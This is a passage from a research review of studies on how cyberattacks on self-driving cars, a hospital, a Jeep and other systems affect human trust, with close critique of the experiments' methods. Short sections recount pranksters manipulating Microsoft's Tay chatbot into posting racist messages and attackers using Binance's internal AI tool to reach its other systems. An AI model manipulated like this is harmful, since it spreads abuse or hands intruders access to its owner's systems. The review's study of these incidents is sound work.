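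The result is also only weak evidence that the update didn't help, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If the two groups had 20 people each, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a short message, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

To measure trust without a questionnaire, Lim and colleagues filmed the participants' legs. Software analysed 144,522 frames, one from every half second of video, to estimate the positions of joints such as knees and ankles. It then sorted the usable frames into four clusters. The researchers expected these to match a foot on the brake (5,912 frames), on the accelerator (10,618), hovering between the pedals (23,426) and off both (17,503). If the clusters do match, participants hovered in about 41 percent of the sorted frames and had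 a foot on the brake in about 10 percent.

Those counts combine all three drives, so they don't show whether people moved towards the brake after the car ran a light. The software also sometimes mistook one person for two or lost track of the lower body, and the team was still checking its accuracy. Hovering is also hard to interpret, because a driver who hovers may distrust the car or may just be supervising it as a careful driver should.

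Two features of the experiment could have exaggerated the loss of trust. Participants knew from the start that the study was about trust and cybersecurity threats, so they could guess what the researchers expected. The drives were also prerecorded, but the researchers did not tell participants this and invited them to use the pedals whenever they felt the need. Anyone who braked at the red light would have found that the pedal did nothing, which could itself have reduced their trust in the car.

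### Ransomware in a car that keeps driving well

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) put drivers in a simulated car that could drive itself on a motorway. The drivers could take over at any moment, although the car never prompted them to, and they remained responsible if the system failed. Of the 38 volunteers, 37 completed the study and one dropped out with simulator sickness.

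Each volunteer made three 12-minute trips and worked on a word-search puzzle while the car drove. One trip was normal. On another, the turn signals did not come on when the car overtook, and no warning appeared. On the third, a ransomware message filled the central screen during the same manoeuvre. The message addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data the driver had typed in before the trip. Drivers could dismiss it with a button marked "Pay after my trip". The car drove equally well on all three trips.

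Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the trips (p = 0.418). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 42 percent of the time. A second questionnaire, which the drivers answered before and after the whole session, found no significant change either. The 2023 article's discussion describes a drop in trust after both failures, but its statistical tests don't support an average fall. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team on a 38-person experiment, also reports in its abstract that trust fell, especially after the ransomware.

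Drivers who took control after either failure rated their trust lower than drivers who left the car in charge. Low trust may have led them to take over, but they gave the ratings afterwards, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just done.

No driver took control on the normal trip. Six did so after the signal failure and nine after the ransomware, a difference that was not significant. Among the drivers whose recordings the software did not lose, 81 percent left the car in control after the signal failure and 73 percent after the ransomware. Only one of the six who took over after the signal failure reported noticing the missing signals. The others may have been reacting to the traffic.

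The ransomware had a clearer effect on whether drivers resumed the word search. After it appeared, 24 drivers did, compared with 32 after the signal failure. Payre and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure trust by whether people resume such a task. But this may partly measure distraction, because people would probably stop to read a ransom demand with their name on it even if they trusted the car completely.

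Drivers who took over steered less smoothly than the car did. After the ransomware, the median variation in steering-wheel angle was 13.8 for drivers who took over and 4.3 where the car kept driving. After the signal failure, the medians were 13.2 and 7.8. Drivers who took over after the ransomware also went slower, at a median of about 57 mph compared with 61. Those who took over after the signal failure held a steadier speed than the car, which had been accelerating to overtake. One driver took over after seeing the ransomware and crashed about four seconds later.

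Nobody took over on the normal trip, so these figures can't show whether the shock made people drive worse than usual. The crash does show that taking over from a hacked system can be dangerous. The ransomware never affected the driving, so the driver who crashed would have been safer leaving the car in control, but had no way of knowing that.

For *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*, Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) also asked drivers whether they had noticed anything abnormal. Some took the ransomware for a glitch or spam, while others realised it was a hack. One asked, "Is it the tablet or the automated driving system that is hacked?" Drivers worried more about the car's behaviour than about their data. One was "far less confident with the technology", but another called the attack the carmaker's problem. Several said the attack hadn't affected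 them much because they knew they were in an experiment.

A driver who mistakes ransomware for spam has seen the attack without recognizing it, so a visible message does not guarantee discovery, the second link in the chain from attack to lower reliance. The answers may also help explain why so many drivers left the car in control. Payre and colleagues conclude that drivers treat the car's connected features and its driving as separate things. In Lee and See's terms, the drivers' trust was fairly specific, since they could distrust the screen and still trust the steering. This is some evidence against spillover, even within one car.

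### Young volunteers and short sessions

Most of these volunteers were young, and many were highly educated. In the robotaxi study, 62 percent were aged 21 to 30 and 80 percent had a master's degree or a doctorate. Lim's participants averaged 24.5 years old. Payre's drivers were older, averaging 36, and at least one of their reactions differed by age. Asked on a five-point scale whether they had considered paying the ransom, drivers under 33 averaged 2.53 and older drivers averaged 1.11.

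A sample of graduates who are interested in the technology could lose either more or less trust than the public. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a survey of 2,062 people in four countries, in which more educated people saw cybersecurity as less of a barrier to self-driving cars, but people who knew more about cybersecurity and about the cars saw it as more of a barrier.

All three experiments also ended within an hour or two. The robotaxi passengers said how willing they were to ride again minutes after a bad ride, when they were probably most upset, so their answers don't show that they would never ride again. Someone who says they won't use robotaxis might still take one late at night if nothing else is available. To test whether the reluctance lasts, researchers would have to contact the same people months later and offer them a real ride, ideally with a human-driven taxi as the alternative.

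Another problem is that people's self-reported trust can differ from their behaviour. In Payre's experiment, average trust ratings hardly differed between trips, but fewer drivers returned to the puzzle after the ransomware than after the signal failure. The robotaxi passengers had to finish each ride and begin the next, so their ratings are the only evidence of what they would have done if they had had a choice.

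### Separating the attack from the failure

None of these experiments compares an attack with an equally noticeable and dangerous malfunction, so they cannot show whether people react to the fact that it is an attack.

| Event | Was it obvious? | Was the driving dangerous? | Did people know it was an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route change (Alam and colleagues) | To anyone following the route | No | Nothing told them |
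| Ransomware on the tablet (Alam and colleagues) | Yes | No, but the message held the trip to ransom | The message made it plain |
| Missed stop sign, red light and crossing (Lim and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | A notice told them afterwards |
| Missing turn signals (Payre and colleagues) | Barely | Slightly, for other road users | It was a malfunction |
| Ransomware on the car's screen (Payre and colleagues) | Yes | No | Some took it for a glitch or spam |

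Payre's experiment comes closest to separating the effect of an attack from that of a malfunction, since it includes both. But many drivers probably missed the malfunction, whereas the ransomware filled a screen. If the ransomware had more effect, that could be because it was easier to notice rather than because it was malicious. A fairer comparison would have filled the same screen with an error message.

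Related experiments cover parts of the gap. *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (2025), a simulator study of 45 drivers, varied whether an attack threatened safety. It found that the more dangerous attacks required more mental effort from drivers, but it did not compare attacks with malfunctions and focused on attention and response times. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, a thesis from Old Dominion University in Virginia, compares different kinds of attack. *How Can I Trust You?* examined risk and ordinary automation failures, and asked drivers to rate their trust eight times per drive.

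Abd, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) simulated an attack on a prosthetic arm in *Simulated robotic device malfunctions resembling malicious cyberattacks impact human perception of trust*. As the title implies, an attack and a malfunction can look the same to the person using the device. The missing experiment is therefore fairly easy to design, because researchers can show everyone the same failure and change only the explanation.

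The experiment would have four groups, formed by crossing two causes with two levels of severity. The car would take a wrong turning in the minor incident and run a red light in the dangerous one. At each level of severity, half the participants would then read that an outsider had tampered with the software, and the other half that the software had a fault. The two notices would be the same length and appear on the same screen. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues used a similar structure to study blame and trust in *The Blame Game*. In their study, 206 people read accounts of traffic incidents that varied in severity and in whether a person or a computer was driving.

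Each participant would see only one incident, so that nobody could guess the study's purpose by comparing rides. Participants would rate their trust before the incident, after the notice and after another drive without faults. They would also choose between the automated car and a human driver for a last trip, which would measure reliance, and rate a car from another maker, which would measure spillover. The researchers would have to check what each person thought had caused the failure, since some of Payre's drivers mistook a hack for a glitch. They would also have to keep the company's reply the same in every group, because Marcinkiewicz and colleagues found that the reply affects how far trust falls.

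Such an experiment would need far more people than the simulator studies had. The gap in trust between Alam's two attacks was about 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall gap of that size between attacks and malfunctions, researchers would need about 350 people. To have the same chance of detecting a change of that size in the gap between minor and dangerous incidents, they would need about 1,400. They would probably have to run the experiment online with animations, then repeat the most informative part in a simulator.

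The table gives four patterns that could emerge, with invented figures for the number of points by which trust falls on a five-point scale.

| Pattern | Minor malfunction | Minor attack | Dangerous malfunction | Dangerous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only severity matters | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| An attack always costs more | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| People excuse a hacked car | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
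| An attack costs more only when the incident is minor | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If trust depended only on how severe a failure was, hacking would erode it only by making cars fail. Findings about faulty pumps would then apply to hacked cars, and a carmaker worried about trust would have no reason to fear a hack more than an equally severe bug. If people instead excused the car and blamed the attacker, an attack would do less to reduce their reliance on the car, and companies would have a motive to describe their own bugs as sabotage.

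If hacking caused an extra loss of trust only in minor incidents, that would suggest people treat a harmless hack as a warning that the hacker might have been able to do something worse, such as sending the car through a red light instead of down the wrong street. Security writers would then be right to worry about attacks that do no damage.

Even if attacks always reduced trust more, the reason would still be unclear. People might resent the malice, or they might reasonably expect the attacker to try again. In a follow-up, researchers could convince half the participants that nobody could use the same weakness again. If the extra loss of trust disappeared in that group, it had come from the perceived risk of another attack. If it remained, something about the attack itself had damaged trust, and repairing the software would not be enough to restore it.

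## How a company's response to an attack changes trust: experiments in the UK and Japan

After an attack on its product, a company can decide how soon to tell customers and what to offer them. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments, two in the UK and one in Japan, to test how much these choices affect trust. They showed 473 people a self-driving car under attack, then described either a good or a bad response by the company. Average trust in the car fell by 30 to 46 points out of 100, depending on the experiment. People who read about a good response lost less trust, but still trusted the car much less than they had at the start.

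### Five buses and a failing dashboard

Participants first read a review of an imaginary car called Vehicle X. The review rated ten features, such as comfort, running costs and safety, from zero to five stars. Nine of the ratings were the same for everyone, but the tenth, labelled "cyber", was 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars, depending on the group. The researchers told everyone that the car met the minimum legal requirements.

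Participants then watched an animated journey from inside the car, which came up behind a bus five times. It overtook the first, third and fifth buses, when the road was clear, and waited behind the other two. The dashboard failed while the car was overtaking the last bus. According to *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan, 2023), a report on a pilot with 54 people, the speedometer swung between 0 and 100 mph, icons flashed and an alarm sounded, while the car was still travelling at 30 mph. The researchers then told everyone that a cyber attack had caused the failure.

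Finally, each participant read four statements about what the company did next.

| | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Carried out its plan for incidents and recovery | Had no such plan |
| Containment | Isolated the incident | Failed to isolate it |
| Authorities | Reported it in good time | Failed to report it in good time |
| Customers | Told them promptly and offered compensation | Did not tell them promptly and offered no compensation |

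Every participant watched a journey that included an attack, so the fall in trust combines the effect of an alarming dashboard with the effect of learning that someone had caused the failure on purpose.

### Trust after a good or bad response

In Experiment 1, with 163 participants in the UK, average trust in the car fell from 79.74 after the review to 34.20 at the end. Trust in the company fell from 69.64 to 33.23. The final ratings depended heavily on the company's response.

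| Security rating | Trust in the car, good response | Trust in the car, bad response | Trust in the company, good response | Trust in the company, bad response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (4.8 stars) | 49 | 25 | 54 | 17 |
| Medium (3.0 stars) | 39 | 23 | 45 | 21 |
| Low (0.8 stars) | 43 | 26 | 44 | 16 |

Across the three security ratings, the response made a difference of about 30 points to trust in the company and 19 points to trust in the car. The larger effect on trust in the company makes sense, because the statements described the company's behavior and included almost nothing about the car. Some effect on trust in the car is also reasonable, because the same company has to find and fix the weakness.

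These figures don't show that a good response repairs trust, because every group read about a response. The gap could come from good conduct raising trust, bad conduct lowering it further, or both. Participants also rated the car after the attack and before they read about the response, but they used a different questionnaire from the one at the end, so the two ratings can't be compared directly. In the bad response, the company had no plan, failed to contain the attack, reported it late and kept its customers waiting, and the experiment can't show which of these failures reduced trust the most.

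The starting level of trust in Vehicle X is also unusual. Before reading the review, the same participants rated their trust in self-driving cars in general at an average of only 36.64. When they then judged Vehicle X, an imaginary car, by its star rating, their average was more than twice that. The second pair of experiments shows the same rise and fall.

| Participants | Self-driving cars in general, at the start | Vehicle X, after the review | Vehicle X, at the end |
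|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, UK (163 people) | 36.64 | 79.74 | 34.20 |
| Experiment 2a, UK (155 people) | 41.21 | 76.24 | 32.22 |
| Experiment 2b, Japan (155 people) | 47.86 | 65.79 | 35.68 |

Much of the trust that participants lost was therefore trust they had gained minutes earlier from a product review. The Japanese participants gained less trust from the review than the British participants did, and then lost less. In Experiments 2a and 2b, participants' final trust in Vehicle X was 9 to 12 points below their initial trust in self-driving cars in general, so the attack probably did more than cancel the effect of the review. But if Yang and colleagues are right that a long record cushions trust, someone whose trust comes from two years of taking robotaxis to work would lose less of it after a single attack.

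### Blame for an outsider's attack

Participants tended to blame the company even though an outsider had attacked it. In Experiment 1, they rated their agreement that the company was "most to blame" from 0 to 100. Group averages ranged from 52 to 63 when the company responded well and from 64 to 77 when it responded badly. None of the four questions about blame mentioned the attacker, so the answers don't show how participants would have divided the blame between the company and the hacker.

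Even when the car had 4.8 stars for security and the company responded well, participants gave an average rating of 77 to the statement that the company could have been better prepared. Many people may treat a successful attack as proof of poor preparation, whatever the company did beforehand. One participant wrote that their opinion of the company had gone "from 'competent' to 'negligent' immediately".

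Marcinkiewicz and colleagues found that the effect of the company's response on blame largely disappeared once they adjusted for how appropriate each participant thought the response was. They conclude that the response affects blame through this judgement. The adjustment gives limited support for that conclusion, because participants rated the good response at 70 to 75 for appropriateness and the bad one at 8 to 14, so the rating mostly reflects which set of statements they had read.

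### When people understood the security rating

In Experiment 1, the security rating affected trust in the company before the journey, but not trust in the car. After the attack, it had no significant effect on trust in either. One likely reason is that many participants didn't know what "cyber" meant. When asked how desirable each of the ten features was, participants ranked the security rating last, below the car's design. Some wrote that they had understood the word "cyber" only when the attack happened.

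In the second pair of experiments, the researchers added a short description of every feature. They defined "cyber" as the car's ability to identify and protect itself against incidents that could expose users' information or cause disruption or harm. Cyber rose to fifth place in both countries, just behind running costs. This time, a medium or high cyber rating also gave people more initial trust in both the car and the company than a low rating did.

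The definition also affected trust after the attack. Before participants knew how the company had responded, they trusted the highly rated car about six points more than the other two versions. By the end, the rating had no significant effect across the two countries combined, but the countries differed. British participants' trust in the poorly rated car averaged 20, compared with 37 among Japanese participants. Based on the British averages, trust in the two better-rated versions was about 38, so a poor rating seems to have lowered British participants' trust by about 18 points. A product's security grade may therefore affect trust after an attack, provided that buyers know what the grade covers.

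A high rating could also lower trust when a bad response followed. In the pilot, the group that read about a high rating and then a bad response trusted the car least at the end, with an average of 9.9, but this group had only nine people. In Experiment 1, the group with the same combination had the lowest trust in other self-driving cars (30) and the lowest willingness to use one (26). Marcinkiewicz and colleagues suggest that high expectations made the disappointment worse. This is plausible, but the statistical tests found no significant combined effect of rating and response.

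Another possible explanation is that some participants in that group lost trust in reviews of self-driving cars as well as in the company. Their materials described a company with 4.8 stars for security but no plan for dealing with an attack, so they had good reason to think the rating was wrong.

### British and Japanese participants

To compare the countries, the researchers recruited 545 people in Japan and chose 155 who resembled the British participants in age, gender and attitudes to self-driving cars. The company's response affected trust in both countries, though less than in Experiment 1.

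| Average trust at the end | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Car, UK | 38 | 26 |
| Car, Japan | 44 | 28 |
| Company, UK | 38 | 20 |
| Company, Japan | 48 | 27 |

Japanese participants also blamed the company less than UK participants did. After a bad response, their average agreement that the company was most to blame was 58, compared with 71 in the UK. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist society may be more tolerant of an organisation's failings, while people in an individualist society expect organisations to manage risks in advance.

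The experiments didn't measure either attitude, and other differences could account for the result. The Japanese participants agreed less strongly that products with higher ratings are better or more trustworthy, which could explain why a low security rating did the company less harm in Japan. Their trust also started lower and ended slightly higher than the UK participants' trust, which suggests they may have avoided the ends of the scale. The two groups also came from different recruitment websites, whose users may not represent their countries.

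### Apologies, disclosure and compensation

Trust repair means both the recovery of trust after a failure and the steps taken to recover it. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that it won't happen again, and a request for forgiveness. The good response in the car experiments included only an offer of repair, in the form of compensation. The company never said sorry or explained how the attacker had got in. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues mainly tested competent handling and prompt disclosure, so a full apology might have worked better.

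The research on data breaches that they review supports both approaches. Muzatko and Bansal (2018) found that when a company delayed announcing a breach, customers immediately lost more trust and the company had less chance to repair it later. Bentley and Ma (2020) tested different parts of an apology after a breach and found that admitting fault, sincerity, promises and efforts to make amends all helped.

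Experiments with robots suggest how much an apology can achieve. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust in a robot averaged 76.5 out of 100 after it completed a delivery and 57.0 after it failed. An apology largely restored their ratings of the robot's communication but only partly restored their ratings of its competence. Ninety percent were willing to let the robot try again after one failure, and 63 percent after two.

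Repeated failures are a particular problem after a hack, because the attacker may come back. According to research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. Promises can also backfire. In an experiment cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot that broke its promise to do better lost more trust than one that had not responded at all. A carmaker can truthfully say that it has fixed one weakness, but it would be unwise to promise that nobody will hack its cars again.

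Pointing out that an outsider was responsible may limit the loss of trust, but it doesn't prevent it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which explanations helped most when they blamed a robot's failure on external causes, and least when they blamed it on a lack of integrity. A hack is an external cause, but everyone in the car experiments heard that explanation and still lost a lot of trust. They might have lost even more if they had been told the company's own software was at fault. Blaming the hacker is different from denying responsibility, which can do more harm than not trying to repair trust at all.

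These results seem to conflict with the simulator study by Lim and colleagues, in which news that a weakness had been mitigated did not significantly repair trust. The studies probably differ mainly in what they compared. Lim and colleagues compared people who received the news with people who did not, whereas Marcinkiewicz and colleagues compared a good response with a terrible one. The two sets of results agree if most of the difference in trust between the good and terrible responses came from the terrible one lowering trust.

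The messages also differed in content. A notice about a fix concerns the car's performance, which Lim's participants had just seen for themselves when the car ran a red light. Prompt disclosure and compensation are evidence of how the company treats its customers, which people can't learn from watching the car. Trust in Vehicle X was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations higher after the good response than after the bad one. Lim's small study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

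When nobody has attacked the car, good driving may repair trust better than any message. In *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers' trust fell immediately after an ordinary automation failure in a simulator but fully recovered over time. Lim's participants regained only part of their trust after a faultless drive, but that may be because of the red light rather than the hacker.

### Trust in other self-driving cars

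In Experiment 1, the researchers also tested for spillover to attitudes towards self-driving cars in general. Average trust in them rose from 36.64 before the experiment to 41.10 afterwards, a small but statistically significant increase, but willingness to use one fell from 49.77 to 42.57.

The questions before and after don't quite match. At the start, participants imagined large numbers of self-driving cars on UK roads and rated how much they trusted the technology. At the end, they rated self-driving cars other than Vehicle X. Some may have trusted these more because nobody had just hacked them, and others because they had seen a car deal sensibly with four buses in a row. No group saw the same journey without the attack, so it is impossible to say how much trust would have risen in that case.

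The two responses can still be compared because the researchers assigned them at random. The figures below combine the three security ratings.

| Self-driving cars in general, Experiment 1 | Before | After a good response | After a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 37 | 47 | 35 |
| Willingness to use one | 50 | 49 | 37 |

A bad response from one company lowered trust in other companies' cars by about 12 points compared with a good response. This spillover was weaker than the effects on trust in Vehicle X (19 points) and its maker (30 points). After a good response, people were about as willing to use a self-driving car as they had been before the attack.

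In Experiments 2a and 2b combined, the effect of the response on trust in other cars was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that people distrusted only the one car. But the effect on willingness to use other cars was significant (p = 0.013), and both effects were in the same direction as in Experiment 1. The effect on trust was about 0.4 standard deviations in Experiment 1 and 0.2 in Experiments 2a and 2b, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together, the experiments suggest that a company's bad conduct does some harm to its rivals.

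Phil Morgan, the psychologist who co-wrote the study, gave a much starker warning in 2025 while the paper was under review. He told UNSW that if there were 10,000 self-driving cars in Australia and an attack happened now, "chances are a lot of people would never get in one again". The published experiments don't support such a strong prediction. They didn't measure whether people would give up self-driving cars for good, and average willingness to use one, measured minutes after an attack, fell by only seven points. Some participants may still have decided never to ride in one, but the paper doesn't report how many chose the bottom of the scale.

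Morgan may still be right about a worse attack. He had in mind cars that trap their passengers or drive through red lights, perhaps with hundreds hacked at once. The attack on Vehicle X disrupted a dashboard and hurt nobody. He also recommends preparing passengers for attacks, as airlines do for emergencies with safety cards and briefings, but the car experiments didn't test that.

Studies of government software failures provide evidence of broader spillover. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people in total. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. On a scale from 1 to 7, they then rated how likely another algorithm or another person was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.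 The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers found similar gaps in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalise more from algorithms than from people because they think all algorithms are alike. In one study, some participants read that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. They rated the second algorithm 4.64 on average, compared with 5.28 among participants who had not read this. Their rating no longer differed significantly from the rating for a person. The gap between the algorithm and the person also disappeared when a human would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

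None of these failures was an attack. All the participants also read about some kind of failure, so some of the gap between algorithms and people could reflect what participants already thought of algorithms. The studies of behaviour also suggest this. After reading about an algorithm's failure, people said they were less likely to apply for benefits that another algorithm would calculate. But the belief that the second algorithm would also fail explained only about 25 to 30 percent of the difference from the human version. The rest had some other source, and people may simply not want software to decide their benefits.

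Another study by Longoni and colleagues may explain why spillover looked weaker for cars. They described the same scandal as the failure of an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked participants how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants mostly blamed the brand's failure on people rather than software. People who read about Vehicle X also read in detail about what the company behind it did, so they may have seen the attack as one firm's failure. If this is right, a headline about a hacked "self-driving car" would harm the industry more than one that named the manufacturer.

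Rival carmakers would then have a reason to stress how different their systems are, which would sometimes mislead people. If two manufacturers buy the same driving software, an attack on one is good evidence that the other is vulnerable too, and customers who believed the reassurance would trust a car that could be hacked in the same way.

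## Real attacks and public opinion

In the car experiments, researchers told participants about the attack or showed it to them on a screen. Many people never hear about a real attack, and those who do are also reacting to other news that week. Researchers have seldom measured public trust around the time of a real attack. The best measurement so far comes from Germany, but it is of people's confidence in their government around an attack on a hospital's ordinary computers.

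### Ransomware at a Düsseldorf hospital

In September 2020, ransomware locked 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, reports that the hospital cancelled hundreds of operations and stopped admitting new patients. Staff sent a 78-year-old woman who needed emergency treatment to another hospital about 30 km away, where she died. Headlines around the world linked her death to the hackers, although Lëtzebuerger Journal's *The Cyber Pandemic* reports that investigators later found she would probably have died anyway.

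The attackers encrypted files, as ransomware gangs have done to thousands of organisations that use no AI. They did not target a machine-learning system.

About three weeks later, the political scientists Gomez and Shandler surveyed 707 residents of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Düsseldorf. To find out who had heard of the attack, they asked which of several events had recently happened in the city. The wrong answers included a fire at the city library and the mayor's resignation over corruption. Although newspapers had called the ransomware attack deadly, only about 58 percent of respondents picked it.

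Everyone also rated, from 1 to 6, how confident they were that the German government and security agencies could prevent various cyberattacks. Gomez and Shandler then matched people who knew of the attack with similar people who did not, which left 595 people. Those who knew were 0.20 points less confident. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.37, so the effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

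The survey also measured emotions on six-point scales. People who knew of the attack were angrier and felt more dread, a fear of what might come next. Angrier people tended to have more confidence in the government, while people who felt more dread tended to have less.

| | Anger | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between people who knew and people who did not | +0.493 | +0.163 |
| Change in confidence for each extra point of the emotion | +0.135 | −0.370 |
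| Resulting change in confidence | +0.067 | −0.061 |

Dread and anger together explain almost none of the 0.20-point gap in confidence, although Gomez and Shandler conclude that confidence fell because dread outweighed anger. A one-point rise in dread lowered confidence more than a one-point rise in anger increased it, but the attack raised anger three times as much as dread, so the two effects almost exactly cancel. People may instead have lost confidence because learning that criminals shut down a hospital is a good reason to doubt that the authorities can prevent such attacks.

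Nobody had asked these people the same questions before the attack, so the survey shows a gap between two groups, not a fall over time. People who follow the news closely were more likely to know about the ransomware, and they may already have had less confidence in the government before the attack. Matching corrects only for differences the survey recorded, such as age and income.

People who knew more details of the incident felt less dread, and Gomez and Shandler advise leaders to release more information after an attack. That is probably good advice, but the survey did not assign the information at random, and calmer people may be more willing to read the details. General knowledge about cyberattacks seems to have the opposite effect. Pyke and Rovira (2021), in *Predicting individual differences to cyber attacks*, found that people with more of this knowledge trusted technology more overall,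 but trusted it less when they read a scenario describing an attack, perhaps because they were better able to recognise the danger.

The Düsseldorf survey is part of a larger programme. An article for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes dozens of experiments by the same group on political effects, such as loss of trust in government. Some 10,000 people in the United States, England, Israel and Germany took part. The experiments make it plausible that an attack on an AI system could reduce public confidence in an institution, but that institution might be a government rather than the system's maker.

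The result also gives a rough idea of how small a drop in confidence a national poll would have to detect. If 58 percent of people know of an attack and each of them loses 0.20 points of confidence, average confidence across the population falls by about 0.12 points on a six-point scale. If the standard deviation of answers is a typical 1.2 points, pollsters would need to survey about 1,700 people before the attack and about 1,700 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall.

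### The Jeep that hackers stopped on a highway

In July 2015 the journalist Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee onto a highway in St. Louis while two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, hacked it from a house miles away. Greenberg had agreed to this, and described it in *Hackers Remotely Kill a Jeep on the Highway* (2015) for the magazine Wired. The researchers got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection. They switched on the wipers, turned up the radio and then cut the transmission, so the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. Within days Fiat Chrysler, Jeep's owner, recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software.

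A human was driving the Jeep, so this was not an attack on a learned system either. But the public found out an unusual amount about it. There was a video, the car model was named, and there was an official recall, so the carmaker could not plausibly claim that the attack was only theoretical.

Soon afterwards the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book surveyed members of its consumer panel. Seventy-two percent had heard of the hack, and 41 percent said they would take it into account when they next bought or leased a car. The company had not asked the panel about hacking just before the story broke, so the survey cannot show whether opinions changed. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour while the story was still recent.

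Sales give little sign that buyers followed through. Fiat Chrysler reported US sales of about 179,000 Jeep Cherokees in 2014 and about 220,000 in 2015. This is weak evidence, because half of 2015 had passed before the hack, petrol was cheap and most SUVs were selling well. Sales might have grown faster without the hack. But the figures do rule out anything like a mass refusal to buy the car. Perhaps buyers thought the recall had solved the problem, or assumed that every other new car was just as vulnerable.

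### Tay

In March 2016, pranksters taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a machine-learning system, to post racist messages. The attack took place on Twitter, where anyone could read the results within minutes. Peter Lee, then the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised two days after Tay's launch and said the company took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

The best evidence on how people reacted to Tay comes from Gina Neff and Peter Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), which studied what Twitter users wrote about it. Some described Tay as a victim, corrupted by the people who had talked to it. Others saw it as a threat and took its messages as a sign of what AI could become. These views have opposite implications for trust in AI, because people who pity Tay think worse of Twitter's users, while those who fear it have started to blame AI in general.

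Neff and Nagy could not say which view was more common among the public, because people who post about a chatbot are not a random sample. No major survey appears to have asked the same question about AI shortly before and after the attack. No one could have measured whether people stopped using Tay, because Microsoft withdrew it within a day. If the attack made people wary of chatbots, the effect was too weak or too brief to stop them from adopting ChatGPT in enormous numbers less than seven years later.

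### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to the company's own account, reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), the attackers approached staff through fake job interviews and used an internal Binance AI tool. Taking over a company's AI tool to reach its other systems is an attack on a learned system, and this one was part of one of the largest thefts in history.

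The day after the theft, Fox Business ran *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which presented the theft as a sign of coming attacks by AI. Binance's account of its own hijacked tool did not come out until four days later. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), a report in The Jerusalem Post, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the victim's AI was the only new element and that the other steps didn't require AI.

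These two versions give people different reasons to distrust AI. People who think AI helped the thieves may fear its power, while people who think the thieves hijacked Binance's AI may distrust it because it is easy to manipulate. Only the second reaction fits the warning that attacks on AI systems will erode trust in them, but a survey question about trust in AI would count both as distrust.

Customers' behaviour is easier to measure. Binance resumed withdrawals on 1 November, and customers had taken out a net $4.72 billion by the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). Binance said it would cover the losses. It estimated that the net withdrawals were about 3 percent of the assets on its platform, EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026) reports.

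Some of them did trade elsewhere. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تفقد جزءاً من حصتها السوقية.. والمنافسون يقتنصون الفرص* (2026) reported that Binance lost market share to its rivals after the theft. But Binance's share also changes a good deal in ordinary times, so a dip lasting a few days is hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026) reported that its share of spot trading (trades that settle immediately) among the ten largest exchanges rose from 38.7 to 42.7 percent in a single quarter.

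None of these figures measures trust in AI. The customers had trusted Binance with their money but had never used its internal tool. They would presumably have withdrawn just as much if the thieves had got in with a stolen password. Because the customers moved to rival exchanges, which may well use similar tools, the withdrawals look more like a loss of trust in one company than a rejection of the technology.

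### What customers do after a data breach

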